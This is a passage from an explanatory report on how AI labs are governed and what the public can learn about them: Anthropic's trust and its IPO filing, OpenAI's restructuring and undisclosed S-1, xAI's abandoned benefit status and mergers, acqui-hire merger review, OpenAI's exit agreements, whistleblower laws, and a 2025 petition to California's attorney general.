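But the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats came up for election each year. If each group contained one of the three directors whom general stockholders elect, replacing all three would take three annual meetings. Under Delaware law, stockholders can normally remove directors on such a board early only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something like it. Companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned it in favor of annual elections.

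Even after three years, the Class A holders would have chosen only a minority of the board. The trust would still elect the majority, and the founders' votes would no longer counterbalance it. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, even though the public would also gain votes at that point. He considers the trust a good body for general governance, but not for AI safety.

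### How firmly the trust holds its majority

The trust appears to have less control over one of the four seats it is usually described as electing on Anthropic's seven-member board. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an account from the news aggregator Head Topics, explains that the trust elects three directors directly, while general stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

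Suppose, for example, that the trustees want the board to replace the chief executive because he plans to release a dangerous model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss him themselves, and Popular AI reports that the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to act through directors. They could replace the three directors they choose directly with people who shared their view, but would then have only three of the seven votes. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees would lose by four to three, and they could not remove that director without the committee's consent.

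Under Nasdaq rules, a company is "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees, but its audit committee must still be independent. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

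Anthropic has used only part of the exemption. It told investors that most of its directors and all members of its audit and compensation committees were independent. But its nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder. The exemption exists because of the trust's power, and it lets a founder help decide whether the trust can fill the board's deciding seat.

Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee. That may be right, but Amodei's seat alone doesn't prove it, because the other members could outvote her. Requiring the committee's consent could also serve a reasonable purpose, such as preventing five unelected trustees from taking over a very large company on their own. But the trust's majority is less secure than four seats suggest.

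The trust may have more influence over safety through the people it has already chosen. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. By October he and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, were the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees can also advise the company informally. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point, which seems fair given these powers.

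### What outsiders knew before the filing

Anthropic had published the basic design of the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps investors out of the choice, but it also means nobody outside the trust votes on who represents humanity's long-term interests. Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described it as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named people. The company had to give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions.

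The designers also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the trust gained more seats. This was a cautious choice for an experiment, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. The Information could report only that an "unspecified supermajority" could modify the trust.

That gap led to the most serious early criticism. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also noted that only the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust's terms. The post did not prove that the trust was powerless, but readers had no good way to check whether it was.

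Some more information came from Anthropic's charter, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. Willison (2026) used these documents to trace the company's stated purpose, because a PBC doesn't file public tax returns as a charity does. In 2021 the purpose was to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outsider reading the charter thought the Class T stock might last forever unless the trust decided otherwise, but considered that reading "crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

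Professional analysts did not know much more. Before the S-1 appeared, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 but thought the filing could move it to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook did not yet know whether the founders would have control or whether the trust would keep its status.

| Subject | Known before the filing | What the filing added |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's seats | One of five at first, later a majority | A seventh director whose appointment needs a committee's consent |
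| The trustees' role | Choosing directors, receiving notice of major actions | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| Changing the trust | An unspecified supermajority of stockholders could do it | Employees have votes on certain protections |
| The founders' votes | Nothing official | 50.1% on general matters |
| The end of the special shares | Class T might last forever | Rules for the board after Class F ends, and for Class T passing to a new holder |

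The last item matters because if the Class T share passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the new holder could choose directors who gave the mission little weight. Those directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", but these provisions only impose the balancing duty.

The press had already revealed part of this. The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing special voting shares for its founders, who owned relatively little of the company. In late September Reuters obtained a copy of the draft and described Founder LLC in a report that The Straits Times published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Readers of those reports learned of the main change about a month early but could not read the terms.

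### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together "can overrule" the trust. Anthropic says the trust is meant to operate independently and chooses most of the board. Both accounts could be right, since a body can make its own decisions for years while someone else has the power to change its rules.

The summary at the front of the S-1 is compatible with both. Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors, which allows for exceptions. It also gave employees a vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". The founders evidently need the employees' votes for some changes, or employees would have little reason to hold a separate class. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible, but the summary does not establish it, because neither description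 shows whether a joint vote could take away the trust's seats or only change less important rules.

If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed who can threaten the trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard paper that considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI but stressed that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. On his reading, people inside the company can also defeat the trustees. The trust would then be fairly well protected from investors who want faster profits, but much less so from the executives it is supposed to watch.

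Employees might still be a useful check on the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they could refuse to support an attack on the trust. But they also work for the founders and may own stock whose value depends on the company's growth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to resign unless he was reinstated. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's employees might react the same way if the trust removed a popular chief executive, and they would have formal votes as well as the threat to resign.

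### What OpenAI has yet to disclose

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft S-1 in June 2026, but it has not published an S-1 and now expects to list in 2027. The SEC's staff may therefore have read information that OpenAI's charitable beneficiaries cannot. If OpenAI abandons the listing before it files publicly, it will not have to publish the draft.

A public S-1 would probably answer several questions that the restructuring left open. OpenAI would have to list anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares, which would show the Foundation's current percentage. It would also have to provide audited accounts and describe its share capital, including any important warrants, so the terms of the Foundation's warrant should appear. It would have to attach its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and most important contracts, although it could black out commercially sensitive terms that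 are not material.

The rule on directors' and executives' interests would cover roughly the last three years before the filing. It should reveal more about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman and other insiders hold stakes, which ten state attorneys general have already asked the SEC to examine. But OpenAI wouldn't have to report a deal if the insiders together own less than 10% of the supplier and have no other interest in the deal apart from a seat on the supplier's board. Small holdings in Cerebras might be left out for this reason.

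Other information would probably stay private even after a listing. Form S-1 does not require OpenAI to disclose the valuation that the nonprofit's advisers prepared in 2025, the correspondence with the attorneys general or the Safety and Security Committee's minutes. The contract that gives the committee its power to halt releases could count as a material contract, because a halt might cost the company billions. OpenAI's lawyers might disagree, and the SEC's staff could usefully raise the question.

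A listing could also create pressure to change the October 2025 agreement. An expert interviewed by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it after investors balked at the structure. The California memorandum allows such a change only with the state's written consent. But the public might learn about a request late, because negotiations with the state and the SEC's review of the draft can both be private.

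### Accountability and pressure for profit

Supporters of listings argue that they make companies more accountable, and Anthropic's case supports this on disclosure. Within a few weeks, the public learned who could outvote whom, how much computing power the company had promised to buy and which independence rules it would not follow. Anthropic must now update these disclosures when the facts change, and investors can sue if the disclosures are false. The threshold for suing over the balancing duty is also far lower than at a private lab.

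Public stockholders have much less influence over what Anthropic does with its models. At Meta, for example, activist stockholders spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted until it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. The activists probably helped to publicize the problem, but they could not vote through a solution because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, much as the founders do at Anthropic.

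The opposite worry is that listing makes a lab put profit first. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth". Investors who expect faster growth will not welcome a long delay to a new model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

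The founders' votes protect Anthropic from one form of this pressure, because disappointed investors can't replace the board. Anthropic also warned buyers that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", which should make it harder to sue the company over a costly safety decision. But a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock no matter who holds the votes, so staff and lenders may want the same things as investors.

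OpenAI's experience suggests that staying private does not protect a lab from commercial pressure. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that investors as well as employees pressed for Altman's return in 2023, when OpenAI was private and its investors had no votes on the board. Private investors later made their funding conditional on changes to its structure. Anthropic would also need enormous revenue to meet its commitments to buy computing power even if it had not listed. The listing probably adds some pressure, particularly around quarterly results, but much of the pressure existed already.

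On balance, the listing benefits the public, mainly because people can now see pressures that Anthropic would have faced anyway. The benefit would be larger if the company also disclosed its safety decisions on a regular schedule. If Anthropic delays a model and misses its revenue target, its reports will show the shortfall. The company may have to explain the main reasons, but it could blame a "later product launch" without revealing what its tests had found or who had insisted on the delay.

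## Restructurings that no charity regulator reviews

xAI has never held charitable assets, so no attorney general stood between Elon Musk and the changes he wanted to make to it. Nor did securities law require a prospectus until SpaceX, which had by then absorbed the lab, prepared to sell shares to the public. The people who had to agree were mostly xAI's own stockholders, and the official who received the paperwork was usually a state registrar, whose job is to record documents and not to judge them.

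| Date | What changed | Who had a say or received notice | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk forms X.AI Corp. in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company | Nevada's Secretary of State | The filing went onto the state's register |
| Later in 2023 | It becomes a benefit corporation | Stockholders; Secretary of State | The press reported it late that year |
| May 2024 | It drops that status | Stockholders; Secretary of State | Almost nothing until 25 August 2025 |
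| 28 March 2025 | It buys X, the social network | Stockholders | Musk announced the deal and the two valuations |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Stockholders | An announcement; audited accounts followed in May |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists on Nasdaq | The SEC, from 1 April | A prospectus, from 20 May |

### A benefit corporation for about a year

xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This is much vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's purpose and doesn't mention AI, so it would have been hard to show that any particular product conflicted with it.

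Sources disagree about when xAI took on this status. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the campaign group's safety index, dates the change to April 2023, while The Information based its report on a Nevada filing from late November. SilverFlume's *Nevada incorporation of xAI* (2023), a page from the state's business portal printed on 14 April 2023, lists only two filings, both from 9 March, including the articles of an ordinary for-profit company. If the April date is right, the change probably came in the second half of the month, and the November filing may have repeated it.

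According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 and stopped being a benefit corporation. The New York Times reported a $6 billion funding round for xAI that month. New investors may have wanted a conventional company, as OpenAI's investors did, but nothing public shows that they asked for one.

The amendment was in Nevada's public records, but xAI didn't announce it, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year. In May 2025 Fortune still listed xAI among the labs that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. That spring, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) grouped xAI with Anthropic as labs whose structures grew out of concerns about safety. This was a fair description of how xAI had started, but xAI had already given up that structure.

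xAI's own lawyers also described it to a federal court as a "Nevada benefit corporation" from November 2024, when it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, until at least May 2025. They may have copied an outdated description by mistake. It was still an embarrassing one, because xAI was arguing in that case that OpenAI had abandoned its public purpose. The change became widely known only on 25 August 2025, when the legal nonprofit LASST and the broadcaster CNBC published it.

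### How a company gives up benefit status

In both states the board proposes an amendment to the company's charter, the stockholders vote on it, and the company files it with the state. Neither state asks an official to decide whether the change is good for the public, and the people the company was supposed to benefit have no vote.

Delaware used to require two-thirds of the voting stock to approve the change, but since 2020 a majority has been enough unless the company's certificate requires more. Nevada requires two-thirds of each class of stock, including classes that normally have no vote. Investors holding a small class of stock could therefore block the change in Nevada but probably not in Delaware.

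Nevada also has stricter reporting rules, requiring a benefit corporation to publish a report every year, while a Delaware company has to report only to its stockholders, every two years. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes an annual assessment by an outsider, although under most laws of this type the company assesses itself against an outsider's standard. The company may leave directors' pay and "any financial or proprietary information" out of the report. That is a wide exception for an AI lab, which could call almost any safety test proprietary.

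xAI left the stricter regime after about a year anyway. A two-thirds vote protects investors from each other and from the founder, but it does little for the public when investors and founder all prefer an ordinary company.

The other two labs would find it harder to leave. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of general votes could be enough for the majority that Delaware law requires, but the board would have to propose the amendment first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice and then consent in writing to any change in the company's public benefit mission. xAI had no trust or parent charity, so it didn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the change in advance.

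### Two mergers with the same person on both sides

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms the dates of both mergers and describes each as a deal between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

This matters most for the price. When two independent companies merge, each side bargains for its own stockholders, so the price they agree on is some evidence of what each company is worth. In March 2025 Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. Both companies were private, so there was no market price to check either figure against.

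At those values, X's stockholders were entitled to about 29% of the combined company. If X was really worth $20 billion and xAI was worth the full $80 billion, X's stockholders received about $29 billion of stock for a $20 billion business, and xAI's other investors bore part of the cost. Musk owned shares in both companies, so a wrong price would have hurt him less than someone who had invested only in xAI. The $20 billion figure is hypothetical, and the public was given too little information to tell whether the actual price was wrong.

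The second merger was more than ten times as large and had the same weakness. The Next Web (2026) reported that the all-stock deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. So xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX was still private, and audited accounts for the merged business did not appear until 20 May, 15 weeks after the deal took effect.

xAI's earlier change of form had also made these mergers simpler. If it had still been a Nevada benefit corporation in 2026, folding it into an ordinary company would probably have required another two-thirds vote of every class, and someone might have asked publicly what would happen to its purpose.

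### What SpaceX's prospectus disclosed

SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 April 2026 and published its S-1 on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The S-1 gave outsiders their first reliable account of who controlled the maker of Grok. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering and somewhat less after it.

Musk's power comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. This structure means a founder can outvote everyone else while owning less than a tenth of the company. For example, a founder with 91 of a company's 1,000 shares would have 910 votes if those shares were all Class B, and the other stockholders would have 909 if theirs were all Class A. Musk's actual stake is much larger.

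Under a separate rule, the Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk keeps that majority even if he sells most of his shares, as long as he still holds most of the Class B votes. He also elects the remaining directors as long as he has more than half of all the votes. If he fell below half, other stockholders could win some of those remaining seats.

The public can therefore tell fairly clearly who could hold back a dangerous Grok model. SpaceX's directors could try, but Musk could replace them. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) described his control as complete. SpaceX's mission includes an aim "to understand the true nature of the universe", but the company is an ordinary Texas corporation, so its directors have no legal duty to balance that aim against profit.

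In the filing, SpaceX also recast its past accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X, so readers could see the AI business's results from before the merger. That business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Axios also noted a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80% of SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. Anyone assessing Anthropic's independence would want to know how much it relies on a competitor's data centers.

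SpaceX's stockholders will find it harder to get further information. New Space Economy's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), a trade publication's summary, reports that they must take disputes to arbitration and cannot bring class actions. Arbitration is normally private, so a dispute over the price of the xAI merger might produce many documents that the public would probably not see, unlike Greg Brockman's journals.

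The same summary reports that a stockholder needs $1 million of stock, or 3% of the company, to put a proposal to a vote. Federal rules have long allowed proposals from people who held as little as $2,000 of stock for three years. Musk could defeat any proposal anyway, but the higher threshold makes it harder for small investors to publicize a problem through a proposal, as Meta's activist stockholders did.

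Fan and Nguyen suggest changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would cover a lab like xAI, but a committee whose members all owe their seats to Musk could not resist him for long. The proposal would do more for the public if the law also required the committee to report how often it had objected to a release and whether management had listened.

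### What competition authorities learn and publish

Competition authorities review mergers whether or not a charity is involved. They assess whether a deal will reduce competition, and in doing so collect documents that outsiders would find very useful.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before most large deals. In 2026 the threshold was about $134 million. The parties usually have to wait 30 days after filing before they can close. Their notice includes the merger agreement, financial reports, the main minority stockholders, and the studies that executives or directors used to judge how the deal would affect competition. The studies are often the most revealing part because they were written to advise the company rather than to persuade a regulator.

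The act bars officials from publishing what companies file, except in a court or administrative case, though they may give it to Congress. The rule is reasonable because companies have to file before a deal closes and sometimes before they announce it, when a leak could move share prices or show competitors their plans. But it means the public normally sees the documents only if the government sues to stop the deal. If officials end the waiting period early, they publish the parties' names and little else.

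xAI's two mergers probably did not require even a confidential notice. The rules exempt a deal when the same person already controls both companies, usually by holding at least half the votes in each. From the point of view of competition this makes sense, because companies with the same controller were unlikely to compete hard in the first place. It also leaves out the kind of deal in which nobody independent has checked the price.

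The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They found that the cloud providers had received shares of revenue, consultation rights, some control and exclusivity rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

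The report added to public knowledge, but the law protects confidential commercial information, and the staff described many terms only generally. Readers could learn that a type of right existed, but not always which lab had granted it or how strong it was. The study did not cover xAI.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft became involved in the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal. UK law recognizes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control, and a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger. On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not moved up to de facto control, so the CMA had no merger to investigate.

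The CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition, although some people took this as clearance. Its finding of material influence is probably more useful to the public than the outcome. After seeing internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy even though it appoints none of the directors. However, the CMA reached this view before the October 2025 restructuring, in which Microsoft gave up some of its rights.

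### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

A large company can take over most of what makes a lab valuable without buying the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Inflection continued under new management and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

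The license was not exclusive. American merger rules cover purchases of shares and assets, which can include exclusive licenses, but they generally do not cover hiring people or taking a non-exclusive license, so Microsoft did not file a premerger notice. The FTC reportedly began investigating whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid filing, but it has not announced a result.

Inflection was also a public benefit corporation. It kept that status after most of its staff left, so its stockholders did not need to vote to end it. Suleyman's team continued its work at Microsoft, whose directors have no duty to balance a public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. When xAI dropped its benefit status, the change was recorded in a state register, but a move like Inflection's leaves the charter unchanged and creates no such record. Reid Hoffman, another of Inflection's founders,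 sat on Microsoft's board, which was a possible conflict of interest.

European officials were quicker to treat the deal as a merger. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, made up of the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had been too small a competitor for its loss to matter. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but dropped the case that month, after the EU's top court limited its power to review deals below the usual thresholds. Germany's competition authority came to a similar view in November but found that it could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

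The CMA's decision is a useful precedent because it lets a regulator look at what has moved between two companies, not only at whether shares changed hands. The CMA also published its reasons, which American law did not require anyone to do. But companies don't have to report such deals, because notification in Britain is voluntary, and the CMA first had to find out about this one.

Other companies have since made similar deals. Amazon hired much of the team behind Adept in 2024, and Google did the same with Character.AI. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a license and key staff from Windsurf, a coding startup. The press reported an FTC inquiry into the Adept deal and a Justice Department inquiry into the one with Character.AI, but neither agency has challenged a deal of this type in court. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency would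 look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review. The FTC could learn about them directly, instead of from the press, by requiring notice when a large company pays for a license and hires most of the licensor's staff at about the same time. The notice would stay confidential.

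## Disclosure brought about by employees, campaigners and the press

xAI's change of legal form was on file in Nevada for more than a year before a legal nonprofit and a broadcaster told the public about it. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI also came from people with no official role. Employees know the most about a lab but risk the most by speaking. Campaigners and reporters can speak more freely but depend on others for information.

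### The exit agreements of May 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox revealed these terms on 17 May 2024, in a report that Willison quotes, and said the equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

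Suppose a researcher with $3 million of vested equity left because she thought the nonprofit's board had lost control of the company. She would have risked the whole sum by saying so publicly, or by explaining why she couldn't speak. Outsiders could therefore easily assume that former staff who said nothing were satisfied.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Vox then obtained documents with such terms, signed by Altman and other executives. Altman's signature shows that he could have learned about the terms, though it doesn't prove he had read them.

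On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from their non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This exception could matter a good deal because senior people are presumably more likely to negotiate mutual terms and know how the board works. A spokesperson told CNBC that the old language "doesn't reflect our values".

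In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee said that after the release they were free to criticize the company but still barred from revealing that the non-disparagement agreement had existed. OpenAI gave them permission to reveal it when they asked, but others may not have thought to ask.

In its 2025 letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI listed a whistleblower hotline among the improvements it made after the crisis of November 2023. It had announced those improvements in March 2024, when its exit paperwork still put departing employees' equity at risk. Staff could use the hotline to raise concerns with management, but the exit terms kept those who left from raising them publicly. After OpenAI withdrew the terms, former staff probably found it easier to sign the open letters and court brief of 2025, although some might have taken the risk anyway.

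### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers sent a related complaint to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked the agency to act against agreements that discourage employees from raising concerns with regulators, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies, so it applied to OpenAI.

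The exit terms had drawn attention mainly because they kept people from speaking publicly, while this complaint concerned employees' ability to give information to the government. In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. If employees need permission, their employer learns about a complaint before the regulator does.

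The public has not seen the formal complaint, and the SEC does not appear to have announced any action on it. The letter to Gensler became public because The Washington Post reported on it and Grassley's office, which had received a copy from the whistleblowers, shared it with reporters.

### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, using their own names, asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, made the request (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They opposed the dismissal of Musk's claims (MLex, 2025, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*). NBC San Diego quotes their argument that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders".

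The brief was most useful in explaining why people had joined OpenAI. The former employees wrote that nonprofit control had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". This supports the argument that OpenAI owed its staff an explanation when it changed its structure.

One of them, Todor Markov, also alleged that Altman had misled employees about the confidentiality agreements, according to The Decoder. Markov had worked at the company, but opposing lawyers had not questioned him about the allegation.

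A month later, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the same brief to Bonta in support of the structure the company had adopted in 2019. The lawyers and the former employees agreed that nonprofit control had been valuable but disagreed about whether OpenAI was keeping enough of it.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier lab. The lab may not punish them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees are protected if they reasonably believe that the lab has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly a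 risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 would rarely protect someone who reports on ownership or asset transfers. Suppose an accountant reports that a lab sold a charity's patents to investors for half their value. SB 53 would not protect her, because she doesn't handle safety risks and the low price doesn't endanger anyone.

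A safety researcher would have a better case if a restructuring took away a committee's power to stop dangerous models while the lab's published safety framework still relied on that power. He could then report that the lab was misleading the public about its compliance with the framework, which the act prohibits.

The accountant would have to rely on older laws. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about something they reasonably believe violates a statute or regulation. California protects charitable assets partly by statute, so her report to Bonta should qualify. At a lab that had never held charitable assets, a similar sale might not break any law.

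| Law | What an employee may report | Would an unfair asset transfer qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | Rarely |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Violations of a statute or regulation | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes it broke charity law |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | Only if it may have involved deceiving investors or another securities violation |
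| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Shareholder fraud and similar offenses, mainly at listed companies | Only if it may have involved such an offense |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI-related violations of federal law, and dangers from AI | Probably not, if it broke only state charity law |

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would extend protection beyond California and stop employers from using contracts to make employees give up their rights. Congress does not appear to have passed it as of November 2026.

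These laws mainly protect reports to officials and managers. They would give the accountant little protection if she took her documents to a reporter, and an official who received them might keep them confidential. Whistleblower law could therefore help the state correct an unfair transfer without the public learning about it.

### The petition of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led a coalition of about 60 California nonprofit, philanthropic and labor leaders in petitioning Bonta to sue OpenAI. The petition was a formal step that would oblige him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also wrote to him, pointing out that his office can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes.

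In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition made two main legal claims. The first was that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets, including its research, staff and intellectual property. The petitioners pointed to four events:

- In 2019 OpenAI moved staff and research into its for-profit arm and, they argued, did not report the transfer to the attorney general as California law required.
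- OpenAI removed a commitment to open-source technology from its stated purpose, then used assets it had built up under the old purpose for the new one.
- In November 2023 the nonprofit's board could not make its dismissal of Altman last.
- In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

The second claim was that private investors benefited too much for the nonprofit to keep its federal tax exemption. The petitioners cited reports that Microsoft could take up to 75% of profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that, up to a cap. The nonprofit would get no more than 2%.

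A coalition of more than 50 organizations asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop the restructuring, order a full accounting and transfer the charitable assets to independent nonprofits. It said any valuation should include the right to control OpenAI and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk had offered. The coalition put the assets at up to $300 billion (Economic Security Project, *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta*, 2025). That was roughly the reported value of the whole company, so the figure overstated the nonprofit's share by including what investors and employees were entitled to.

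The petition drew mainly on press reports, tax returns and OpenAI's own announcements. The petitioners complained that they could not establish the size of the nonprofit's current stake, or whether the nonprofit had bargained properly over deals that reduced that stake. They revealed fairly little themselves but prompted OpenAI to disclose more.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first answered publicly that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work", quoted in Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. Its lawyers sent Bonta a much fuller response on 15 May. The letter's contents became public because Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded it to the journalist who writes Obsolete.

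The lawyers disclosed that in 2019 the nonprofit had received a capped equity stake, based on an independent valuation, in exchange for the assets it transferred. They also wrote that OpenAI had reported the change to the attorney general's office, but the document they cited was a registration renewal filed in November 2020, about 20 months after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. There may have been an earlier notice. If not, the state received the formal report too late to examine the transfer before it happened.

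They gave three legal answers. First, the nonprofit's charitable assets were now mainly its interests in the for-profit arm, and OpenAI had not diverted those. Second, a charity can own a business that also benefits investors and employees, just as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. They added that Bonta's own office had recently called tax exemption a question for the Internal Revenue Service. Third, the requested remedies were based on a change of control that OpenAI no longer planned.

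The second answer gave Bonta a good reason to leave the tax claim to federal officials. The first was weaker, because a fair exchange in 2019 would not show that the nonprofit would get one in 2025. The third was correct by 15 May, but the lawyers also accused the petitioners of misconceptions about the nonprofit losing control. That was unfair, because OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control when the petitioners wrote.

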